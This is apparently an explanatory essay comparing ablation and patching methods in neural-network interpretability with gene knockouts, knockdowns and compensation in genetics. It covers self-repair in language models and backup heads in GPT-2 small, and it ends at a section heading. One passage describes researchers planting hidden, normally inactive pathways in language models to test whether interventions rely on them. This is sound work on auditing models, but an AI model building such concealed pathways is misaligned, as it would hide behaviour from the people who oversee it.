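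Removing one attention head changes the residual stream, which can change where later heads attend. *Pattern-preserving* ablation excludes this effect. The researcher runs the intact network and records where every head attends, then runs it again with one head's output set to zero and all the other heads forced to attend where they did before. In a network made only of attention layers, this is the same, apart from a rescaling step, as subtracting from the final logits every contribution that passed through the removed head.

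Researchers can also edit the weights. A head computes an internal vector *a* and multiplies it by a matrix *W* to get what it adds to the residual stream. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, describes an edit that removes a single direction *u*, of length 1, from this calculation:

W → W(I − uuᵀ), which changes the head's output from Wa to Wa − (Wu)(u · a)

The last term is the part of the output that depended on *u*. For a single component, this permanent edit gives exactly the same values throughout the network as leaving the weights alone and changing the component's output during the run. In organisms, however, mutating a gene and destroying its RNA can have different effects.

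### Matching the operations

| Genetic operation | Nearest network operation | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Null allele | Zero ablation, or zeroing a component's weights | Later layers still receive a value, namely zero |
| Partial allele or knockdown | Scaling a component's output down | Close, and the researcher controls the fraction exactly |
| Conditional knockout | Ablation at certain token positions only | Close, since positions share weights much as cells share genes |
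| Rapid protein degradation | Any ablation of a trained network | Close in timing |
| Locking a gene at its average level | Mean ablation | Close, but rarely what geneticists mean by removal |
| Overexpression | Steering | Close, including the risk of artificial effects |
| Rescue | Restorative patching | Partial, as explained below |
| None | Resample and pattern-preserving ablation | No practical counterpart |

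Ablating an attention head after training differs from a classical gene knockout in its timing. A fly with a null allele from conception develops without the gene, but the rest of the network has already adapted to the head by the time researchers remove it. Even zero ablation is therefore more like suddenly destroying a protein in a grown animal. To imitate the classical knockout, researchers would have to train the network again without the head.

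*Steering* means adding a direction to the activations, or multiplying a feature's value, to push the network towards some concept. As with *eyeless*, a strong effect shows what the network can do when pushed. The changes can also be large. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Lindsey and colleagues that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

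Resample ablation has no genetic counterpart because a geneticist would have to supply one cell, moment by moment, with the amounts of a protein that another cell makes in other circumstances. Pattern-preserving ablation would require deleting one gene while holding the responses of many others at their old levels. Neither is practical in a living animal, though both take a few lines of code in a neural network.

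In restorative patching, the researcher corrupts the input, for instance by changing a name in the text, and then copies in one component's activity from a run on the original text. If this restores the right answer, the component's activity carried enough information to do so. This is not quite the same as a genetic rescue, because the component was never missing.

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, report a much closer parallel. They zeroed one row in the last weight matrix of an MLP layer in GENERator, a transformer that predicts DNA sequences. Each row computes one coordinate of what the layer adds to the residual stream. The network's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose from 6.385 to 8.754. When they restored the row's contribution at only the first position of the sequence, the loss returned to 6.386. Restoring it at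 a different position had no effect. In the conditional version, they removed the row's contribution at only the first position, and the loss rose to 8.722. Nearly all of the row's measurable effect therefore comes from a single position, which the full ablation alone could not have shown.

Patching and ablation can give different results for the same component. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score of the right answer on both of two texts. Ablating it lowers the score by 5, but copying its output from one text to the other changes nothing, because the outputs are the same. Khemais proves more generally that patching measures how much a component's contribution differs between two inputs, while ablation measures how large that contribution is on one of them. Similarly, a gene that is equally active in liver and brain can't explain how the two tissues differ, but the animal may still die without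 it.

### Choosing what "absent" means

When a geneticist deletes a gene, the cell can no longer make the gene's product. This gives geneticists a fixed baseline, the complete absence of the gene, for judging other alleles. Ablating a component of a neural network provides no equivalent baseline, because later layers always receive some vector in place of the component's output, and a vector of zeros is as much an input as any other.

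A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a network must choose between "he" and "she", each of which is right half the time. One head outputs 11 when the right word is "he" and 9 when it is "she". The logit of "he" minus that of "she" equals the head's output minus 10. The table gives the logit difference (right answer minus wrong) and the average loss, where loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right word.

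| Head's output | Logit difference on "he" texts | Logit difference on "she" texts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Replaced by the mean, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Resampled | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 | 0.81 |
| Replaced by 0 | −10 | 10 | 5.00 |

With the mean in place, the network guesses evenly, which is the best it can do without knowing which word is right. With zero in place, it predicts "she" with near certainty every time. The head's information is absent in both cases, but the zero also adds a strong false signal, which a geneticist would call a gain of function.

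Li and Janson call the same two effects *deletion* and *spoofing*. Spoofing can make the network treat one input as another, or put later layers into a state that training never prepared them for. With optimal ablation, they try to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Replacing a component's output with any constant removes all its information about the particular input, so if one constant does more harm than another, the extra harm must come from spoofing.

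### The indirect-object task

The best-known case where this choice mattered is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model ranked the right name above the other in 99.3% of more than 100,000 examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

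They first tried zero ablation and found the results noisy. They suggested that later parts of the network may rely on a head's average output as a built-in constant, as in the "he" and "she" example. They therefore used mean ablation and had to choose which inputs to average over. Averaging over sentences from the task itself would have preserved whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that one name occurs twice, which the network uses to find the answer. They instead averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names, so that the replacement would keep the information about where names belong but not about any repetition.

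The resulting circuit contains 26 heads. They carry out roughly the following procedure:

1. *Duplicate token heads* and *induction heads* detect that "John" has already occurred. The induction heads depend on *previous token heads*, which record at each position what the preceding word was.
2. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) pass this on to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
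3. Three *name mover heads* attend to the name that remains, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Two other heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to limit the penalty for confident mistakes. Eight backup heads take over when the name movers are removed.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it. The remaining heads kept 87% of the original logit difference. But when they searched for weak points, they found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, so the circuit does not fully explain how the model does the task.

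They also tested the explanation without relying on a baseline. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. The researchers acknowledge that the sentences are simple enough that someone might have thought of them without a circuit, but the experiment still tests the explanation against the model's ordinary behaviour.

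Li and Janson later used the same task to compare baselines. They measured how much ablating each attention head and MLP layer increased the loss. For the median component, optimal ablation increased the loss only 11.1% as much as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation comes from spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a practical consequence, zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

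Zero ablation still has an advantage over mean ablation. If a component contributes the same useful thing on every input, mean ablation over those inputs leaves that contribution in place, and the component appears unimportant. Mean ablation tests whether the network needs a component's *variation* across the chosen inputs. A knockout removes a gene's constant contribution as well as its variable one, and many genes that every cell needs are active all the time. Zero ablation comes closer to testing what a knockout tests, but it introduces a false signal whose size nobody knows in advance.

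### Pushing a network into unnatural states

An intervention can also mislead by producing the result the researcher expected. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component.

Suppose a layer's activations have two perpendicular directions. Activity along the first differs by 4 between two texts, but no later layer uses it. Activity along the second could change the answer, but it is the same for both texts, so this direction is dormant. A researcher then patches the diagonal between the two directions. The texts differ along the diagonal because it is partly aligned with the first direction, and the patch moves the activations by 2 along each direction. The change along the first has no effect, but the change along the second flips the answer. The researcher concludes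 that the network stores the relevant information along the diagonal, even though the network doesn't use the dormant direction when it processes either text without the patch.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in the indirect-object task, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to Wang and colleagues' circuit. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks, so patching a direction can work. The illusion also affects permanent changes to weights. Earlier researchers had found they could edit a fact by changing weights that did not seem to store it, and a dormant route would explain why.

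Grant and colleagues showed that interventions can easily push a network's activations outside their normal range. If the natural states fill a disc of radius *r*, combining the horizontal coordinate of one state with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a point 1.41*r* from the centre. They examined three common methods on real models, and in each the altered activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other. They call this difference *harmless* if it doesn't affect later layers and *pernicious* if it activates hidden pathways, and they stress that the classification depends on the claim being tested. A patch that is harmless to a claim about the network's final answer might still invalidate one about a particular layer.

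Researchers may not be able to spot pernicious cases by measuring how unusual the altered activations are. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. By switching the pathways off again, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about choosing pronouns, two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these interventions. The activations they produced were, if anything, closer to natural activity than those from the other successful interventions.

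The paper's test keeps later neurons within their natural ranges and measures how much of the answer remains. It worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% on one task, but only in a stress test that forced the search away from the direction the model uses. These results are fairly reassuring about patching, though the test could have missed unusual combinations of neuron values. Liu and Chen did not test zero ablation, which sets values to zero regardless of their natural range.

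### How often one part matters

Only about 20% of yeast's protein-coding genes are essential for growth in laboratory conditions, according to El-Brolosy and Stainier. Biologists can give this figure because they have deleted nearly all of yeast's genes one at a time. Interpretability researchers have no close equivalent for a large model. The nearest they have to a survey is Tzanakakis and colleagues' census of 22 models, some trained on text and others on DNA.

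The census grew out of work on *super weights*, single numbers among a language model's billions whose removal can ruin its output. In each model, Tzanakakis and colleagues zeroed one MLP row with extremely high activations. The change in loss ranged from a 0.79% decrease to a 698.87% increase. In 20 of the 22 models, zeroing this row affected the loss more than the median for five random rows from the same layer, which had almost no effect when zeroed. But the typical difference was under 1%, so in many models even the selected row hardly mattered.

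The largest effect was in the language model SmolLM2-1.7B, where the loss rose to about eight times its original value. A model that assigned equal probability to all of the roughly 49,000 tokens in SmolLM2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. The damaged network did worse than that unless its original loss was below about 1.35, which would be unusually good for ordinary text. Missing information alone would not make the network so confidently wrong, so some of the damage is probably spoofing.

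Comparing the census with the yeast figure does not show whether networks are more or less robust than cells. The yeast figure is a proportion of all genes, whereas the census covered one row per model, chosen for being extreme. Biologists also record a yes-or-no result, whether the yeast grows, while loss changes by degrees and nobody has agreed on how large an increase would make a row "essential". Both results also depend on the test conditions, since a gene that yeast can do without on rich laboratory food may be vital on a poorer diet, and a row that is unnecessary for one set of texts may be needed for another.

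A comparable study would remove every row of one model, one at a time, and count how many removals have an effect above a fixed threshold. Tzanakakis and colleagues did part of this by ablating 36 rows in a single layer of SmolLM2. Removing one row other than the original raised the loss by 287%. Removing the row with the second-highest activation raised it by only 2%, and removing rows with ordinary activations changed it by around a thousandth of a percent. Most single rows in that layer are probably dispensable, but this sample can't be used to estimate the percentage because it deliberately included a large share of the extreme rows.

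A large effect doesn't reveal what a part is for, either. Cells need their protein-making machinery for everything they do, so losing a gene for it disrupts every trait a biologist might measure. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar pattern in networks. They identified the heads and MLP layers that mattered most for each of six tasks, then zeroed each task's set. With one common way of choosing the sets, removing a task's own set reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set did. Sets of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks. The conclusions also held under mean ablation, so they don't depend on setting the parts to zero.

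### Selective neurons

Some neurons in image-recognition networks respond almost exclusively to one kind of object, and researchers once paid much attention to these "cat neurons". Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, reported that deleting them harmed performance no more than deleting neurons with no obvious preference. They also found that deleting neurons did more harm to networks that had memorised their training images than to networks that could classify new ones.

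The first finding depends partly on how importance is measured. Suppose a network recognises 1,000 kinds of object, and losing its cat neuron cuts its accuracy on cats from 80% to 30%. Its overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues that selectivity is a reasonably good guide to a neuron's importance for particular classes, even if it is a poor guide to overall accuracy. But *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) looked at the class that suffered most from each deletion and found a correlation with selectivity of only about 0.22 in magnitude. Some selective neurons were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

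In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos objected that deleting neurons from a finished network, as all these experiments did, can't show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons, and may mislead if other neurons do the same job. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, which is closer to raising an animal without a gene than to removing a protein from an adult. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) treats the results as further reason to doubt that selectivity matters for performance.

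However, according to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), class selectivity is important for learning during the first few passes through the training data. Ablating neurons in a finished network would miss this, just as using a drug to destroy a protein in an adult fly would miss what the protein did in the embryo.

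## Compensation: how organisms and networks respond to a missing part

When a geneticist deletes a gene and the animal looks normal, the gene may have been doing nothing important, or other genes may have taken over its work. Suppose a tissue needs 10 units of a structural protein, and gene A normally supplies 8 while gene B supplies 2. If B's output rises to 10 after A is deleted, the mutant is healthy and A seems unimportant, although it supplies most of the protein in normal animals. The experiment measured the effect of losing A *after the rest of the animal had responded*. Ablating an attention head raises the same problem, because networks often lose much less than the head was contributing.

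### Four ways to get by without a gene

El-Brolosy and Stainier distinguish several reasons why a knockout may have no visible effect. One is redundancy, in which another gene with an overlapping function is already active in the same cells. If that gene's normal output is enough, nothing in the cell has to change.

In other cases, losing a protein triggers compensation through feedback, because the protein normally inhibits a related gene. RPL22, a part of the cell's protein-making machinery, inhibits the similar gene *Rpl22l1*. In mice without *Rpl22*, expression of *Rpl22l1* rises and the cells make proteins normally.

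Many mutations produce faulty RNA, which the cell breaks down. This breakdown can trigger *transcriptional adaptation*, which raises the expression of genes with similar sequences. Organisms such as yeast may also acquire *suppressor mutations* in other genes that partly or fully make up for the loss. Cells with these mutations outgrow the rest, so after many generations a laboratory may be studying a strain that differs genetically from the one it made.

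| Cause | What changes | What sets it off | Expected after a knockdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant genes | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| Feedback | Expression of another gene | Loss of the protein | Yes |
| Transcriptional adaptation | Expression of genes with similar sequences | Decay of the mutant RNA | Only if the treatment breaks up the RNA, and not always then |
| Suppressor mutations | The DNA of another gene | Chance mutation, then selection | Unlikely in a short experiment |

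Comparing a knockout with a knockdown can therefore help identify the cause of compensation. The related protein RBL1 is more abundant both in human immune cells with a mutated *RBL2* gene and in breast cancer cells after *RBL2* knockdown, which suggests feedback. When only the mutant compensates, the protein's absence can't be the trigger.

### The zebrafish that should have had damaged vessels

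The best-known case of this kind involves *egfl7*, a gene for a protein in the material around the cells that line blood vessels. Researchers injected zebrafish embryos with a morpholino, a short synthetic strand that attaches to a gene's RNA and stops the cell from using it to make protein. The embryos developed severe vessel defects, but most fish with a mutated *egfl7* gene had no obvious defects.

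To test whether the morpholino had harmed the embryos through side effects, such as toxicity or binding to the wrong RNA, the researchers injected it into *egfl7* mutants. Biologists had explained many earlier discrepancies by such side effects. The mutants have no working Egfl7 for the morpholino to remove, so any damage it causes them should come from side effects. The injected mutants had minor vessel defects or none.

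That control shows that the severe defects in ordinary embryos came mainly from the loss of Egfl7, so the protein does matter for blood vessels. The mutants must have had some protection that the other embryos lacked. They had higher levels of other proteins found, like Egfl7, in the material around cells, especially Emilins, while the injected non-mutants did not. El-Brolosy and Stainier attribute the discrepancy "at least partly" to this increase. The control is better evidence that the defects were not mainly due to toxicity than it is about which gene compensates, and it would miss a side effect that the extra Emilins also repaired.

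Their review lists nine other genes, in plants, yeast, mice and human cells, for which a mutation does less harm than a knockdown. They could propose a compensating gene for only one of the nine. Researchers had already used the same control in mouse cells without *Azi1*, and the knockdown treatment again had no effect on the mutants. Without that control, a discrepancy between mutant and knockdown could still be due to a bad reagent.

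### How decaying RNA raises the expression of another gene

*Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* (Xie, Jakutis and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in mouse cells that separated RNA decay from mutation, using two related genes, *Actg1* and *Actg2*. An enzyme that cuts RNA destroyed *Actg1* RNA without altering the gene. Within 14 hours *Actg2* expression had risen, although the amount of *Actg1* protein had not noticeably changed. Deleting the whole *Actg1* gene, which leaves no RNA to decay, raised *Actg2* expression much less than mutations that produced unstable RNA did.

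A knockout's effect can therefore depend on how the researcher made it. Full deletions don't trigger this response, so they tend to have more severe effects and are better for measuring what the gene contributes. The result also complicates the use of knockdowns, since some of them destroy RNA. The *egfl7* morpholinos left the RNA in place and only prevented the cell from reading it.

RNA decay happens mostly outside the cell's nucleus, so it was unclear how it could affect genes inside. In *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026) looked for the link by disabling genes across the genome in cells with unstable *Actg1* RNA. These cells also had an added working copy of *Actg1*, so lack of the protein could not explain the results. Losing ILF3, which moves between the nucleus and the rest of the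 cell, reduced *Actg2* expression more than losing any other RNA-binding protein. Without ILF3, *Actg2* expression fell in the mutant cells but not in normal ones. The mutant RNA still decayed as before, so ILF3 seems to act after the decay.

The same researchers put short pieces of RNA into cells and found some that could activate the compensating genes by themselves if the sequences were similar enough. In human cells they found 754 pairs of genes that looked like cases of adaptation, and most of the compensating genes became less active without ILF3. In a rival explanation, a protein called Upf3a binds intact mutant RNA and brings activating enzymes to the related gene. Xie and colleagues' experiment is evidence that this is not the only mechanism, because the RNA they cut had no mutation for Upf3a to act on.

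Transcriptional adaptation is not universal, however. Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, examined 282 wild yeast strains. They found 2,863 cases in which a strain had one normal copy of a gene and one with a mutation expected to cut its protein short. RNA from the mutated copies was scarcer, as expected from decay, but there was no clear sign that the intact copy or related genes compensated. Decay is supposed to trigger adaptation whether or not the cell still has the protein, so the test is fair even though the strains had intact copies. The researchers suggest that these mutations may do too little harm for yeast to have evolved a special response.

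Other evidence suggests that compensation is far from automatic. In *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss*, Venkatesh, Quinn and colleagues (2025) tested in 930 tumours whether losing one copy of a gene was associated with a change in the amount of protein from a related gene. Of 5,128 gene pairs, 12% showed an increase and 10% a decrease. Some of the decreases may occur because the two proteins stabilise each other. In engineered human cells, 14 of 46 pairs showed an increase and three a decrease, but the researchers had favoured genes they expected to compensate.

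### Self-repair in language models

Interpretability researchers encountered a similar problem in 2022, when Wang and colleagues removed the main name mover heads from GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit and other heads took over their role. They suspected that the cause was *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup parts.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Its *total effect* is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced and all later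 layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output might also disrupt later layers.

Two changes explained much of the gap. After an attention layer lost its normal output, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late MLP layers that usually lower the logit of the preferred answer lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation evidently did not require dropout. McGrath and colleagues found it puzzling that a network would be robust to damage that never occurs in normal use. They conjectured that training might occasionally break components, but did not test this.

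Removing a whole layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several model families, typically on a million tokens of general text. They defined the amount of repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain all these results.

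### Rescaling and released brakes

One mechanism involves no later head or neuron. Before a transformer converts its last vector into logits, *layer normalisation* divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. A useful head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The network then divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more. Writing S and S′ for the divisor before and after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda derive

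change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and ablating the head shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The choice of baseline also matters. In one example from the last layer of a small Pythia model, where only rescaling could cause repair, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit.

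Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons that oppose earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the input that made the neuron subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They call this *anti-erasure*. Only a few neurons contributed much to the repair on any one token, and which neurons did so varied between texts.

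Their most speculative proposal is that many heads use the residual stream as a draft answer and add what is missing. If an early head has completed a task, a later head would have nothing to add, but removing the early head would leave the task to the later one. They note that the model does not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or previous token heads, which counts against the proposal, though their evidence for this is anecdotal.

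Does any of this deserve the name "repair"? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts behave the same way before and after an ablation. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. They set this signal to various doses λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is its value for a matching statement with the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

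contribution = own + γλ

A later neuron with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, so it opposes the right verdict. It contributes 1 when the signal is neutral and 4 when the signal is reversed. Someone who saw only the intact and ablated models might conclude that a backup had switched on, although the neuron followed the same rule throughout. With a real switch, the contribution would stay flat over part of the signal's range and then start to change.

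Of the 81, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. This is good evidence against a switch-like response within the range of natural signals, at least on this task. The proportions may not generalise, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions linked to words about truth and falsehood. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This conflicts less with Rushing and Nanda's 30% than it seems to, because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a head's output does.

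### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

Three papers from 2026 returned to the indirect-object circuit, which has three name movers and eight backup heads. *MURANO* (2026) shows that ablation can fail to detect the name movers. Replacing their outputs one at a time with outputs from an altered prompt did more damage than doing the same to any other head tested. But mean-ablating all three together slightly improved the logit difference, from 3.484 to 3.520.

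In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this robustness. On their prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backup heads to their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in those outputs was supporting the answer. When they held the normalisation fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, which rules out rescaling as the main cause here. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the name movers fail. They also found that the response grew as they removed one, two and then three name movers, which would fit a graded rule like Ahmad and colleagues' equally well.

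The results for individual heads are less tidy. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 pairs of prompts to measure how much the logit difference fell when each head took its output from the altered prompt, both with the name movers intact and with them ablated. Ablating the name movers raised the effect of L10H2 (head 2 in layer 10) from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup. Wang and colleagues had singled out four of the eight backups as behaving most like name movers, but the effects of three of those, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, changed by at most 0.02.

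Some of the largest changes were in heads whose contributions had been negative. L11H2 went from −0.36 to 0.24, and L10H7, one of the two heads that normally make the right answer less likely, went from −1.25 to 0.27. Much of what looked like compensation by spare heads may therefore have come from heads that stopped opposing the right answer, as Ahmad and colleagues' account would predict. Their own method could test ten heads in the same circuit, and the seven that followed a straight line all had negative slopes.

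Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results don't directly contradict Gong and colleagues'. The rise from 0.57 to 1.68 and the test with frozen outputs concern all eight backups together, and if several backups can compensate for one another, removing any one of them will have little effect. Gong and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time, with and without the name movers. In about 94% of comparisons between a backup and another head, the backup's effect grew more when the name movers were ablated. But they measured changes across every token the model could produce next, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only the logit difference between two names. The papers also used different replacement values. Still, a head's resemblance to a name mover was a poor predictor of whether its effect on the logit difference would grow.

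### Changing state and computing a new result

In biology, compensation takes time and can leave lasting changes. Xie and colleagues saw *Actg2* expression rise within hours of cutting *Actg1* RNA. The DNA around *Actg2* was more accessible in mutant cells that had carried unstable RNA for at least 28 days, but not after five days of repeated cutting. Suppressor mutations take generations to spread, and descendants inherit them.

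A network with fixed weights cannot change in this way. When researchers ablate a head, later layers apply the same weights to different inputs and produce a different result within a single run. Restoring the head and rerunning the same text reproduces the original result exactly. A network can still be redundant. Anti-erasure, in which ablation lifts a suppression, also works much like the *Rpl22* feedback, although a cell has to make new RNA and protein to respond. Transcriptional adaptation has no obvious counterpart, because an ablated head leaves no debris that could trigger a response in the rest of the network.

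In animals, losing a gene early can have different effects from losing it late. When researchers removed the gene *Rb1* from resting mouse cells, the cells could start dividing again. Resting cells from mice that had lacked *Rb1* throughout the body could not, and El-Brolosy and Stainier attribute this at least partly to an increase in a related protein. A network would have a similar chance to adapt over time only if it were retrained after ablation.

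None of the self-repair experiments above included this step, and Gong and colleagues state that they did no training. Leavitt and Morcos came closer by training networks with a penalty on selective neurons, but they discouraged a property instead of removing a component. To imitate a knockout present from conception, researchers would train a network without a particular attention head and compare it with an intact network trained from the same starting weights on the same data. Removing the head from a trained network and then training the network further would be more like growing a yeast strain until suppressor mutations appear.

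Even training a network from scratch without the head resembles a gene knockout more in timing than in mechanism. A mutant zebrafish compensates using machinery it inherited, and its DNA need not change apart from the one gene, whereas a retrained network could end up with different values for all its weights. The experiment would also test whether training can find *some* solution without the head, which ordinary ablation does not test. GPT-2 small has many heads, so it would probably learn to complete the indirect-object sentences without any particular one, and this would reveal little about what that head does in the original network.

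The comparison could still be informative if suddenly removing the head did serious harm but a network trained without it performed well. This would resemble the *egfl7* result and could have two explanations. Training might have found another route to the answer, or the sudden ablation might have done extra damage by feeding later layers a false signal. Zebrafish researchers tested for side effects by giving the knockdown treatment to mutants. That control would not work here, because zeroing a head that is already missing changes nothing. Researchers would instead have to try different replacement values in the original network, as Li and Janson did, and see how much of the harm remained.

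## Genetic interactions: removing two parts at once

Removing two parts at once can reveal overlapping functions that single removals miss. Geneticists use double mutants, which carry mutations in two genes, to find genes with related functions and, in favourable cases, to work out the order in which genes act. Interpretability researchers have recently begun to measure the same kind of effect in neural networks.

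### What to expect from a double mutant

For a single-celled organism such as yeast, *fitness* usually means how fast a mutant grows compared with a normal strain. Suppose that one mutation reduces growth to 0.8 of normal and another reduces it to 0.5. If the two have nothing to do with each other, the second should halve growth whatever it was before, so the double mutant should grow at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A *genetic interaction* is a departure from this expectation:

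ε = f_AB − f_A × f_B

where f is the fitness of the double or single mutant. A double mutant that grows at 0.1 has a negative interaction of −0.3, and one that grows at 0.5 has a positive interaction of 0.1. The extreme negative case is *synthetic lethality*, in which cells survive either mutation alone but die with both. It interests cancer researchers because a tumour that has already lost one gene of such a pair may be vulnerable to a drug against the other.

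Multiplying the two fitnesses is only one way to calculate the double mutant's expected fitness. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models of cell growth* (2025) calls any such rule a neutrality function, and argues that a good one should classify most pairs of mutations as non-interacting. It also finds that the multiplication rule emerges from models of cell growth, so the rule is convenient and has some theoretical support.

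The choice of rule can reverse the sign of an interaction. If each single mutant grows at 0.6, the multiplication rule predicts 0.36 for the double mutant, while the additive rule, which subtracts both losses from 1, predicts 0.2. A double mutant that grows at 0.3 has a negative interaction by the first rule and a positive one by the second. The two rules are closely related because, as *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* (2025) points out, if fitnesses multiply, their logarithms add. This matters for the comparison with networks because a logit difference is already a logarithm.

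### The yeast map

Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, tested most of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes in pairs. An automated system crossed strains and measured how well the offspring grew. They used complete deletions for genes that yeast can live without. For essential genes, they used temperature-sensitive alleles, which lose some of their function at a temperature where the cells still survive.

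They made more than 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes. These genes form only about 14.7 million pairs, but they tested many pairs more than once, for instance with different alleles. They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. The average gene had a negative interaction with about 2% of the genes tested and a positive one with about 1%, so most pairs behaved as the multiplication rule predicts. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as the others.

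The map is mainly useful for comparing genes' whole lists of interactions. Genes whose products work together tend to interact with the same partners, so a gene's list, called its *profile*, is a clue to its function. One essential gene that biologists knew almost nothing about had a profile like those of genes involved in processing the ends of messenger RNA. Costanzo and colleagues then showed that cells with a damaged copy of this gene processed the ends of RNA poorly, and named the gene *IPA1*. This is much stronger evidence than the similar profiles alone, because the second experiment did not depend on growth rates.

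A single interaction is harder to interpret. Negative interactions often linked genes with related functions, and 63% of gene pairs in the same essential protein complex interacted negatively. A complex already weakened by one mutation may not tolerate another. But losing one member of a nonessential complex may disable the whole complex, so losing a second does no further harm and the interaction is positive. Positive interactions between essential genes showed no clear relation to shared function. About 1,000 genes had few interactions of either kind, and Costanzo and colleagues suggest that some of these genes' interactions would appear only in other conditions or genetic backgrounds.

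### Ordering two genes

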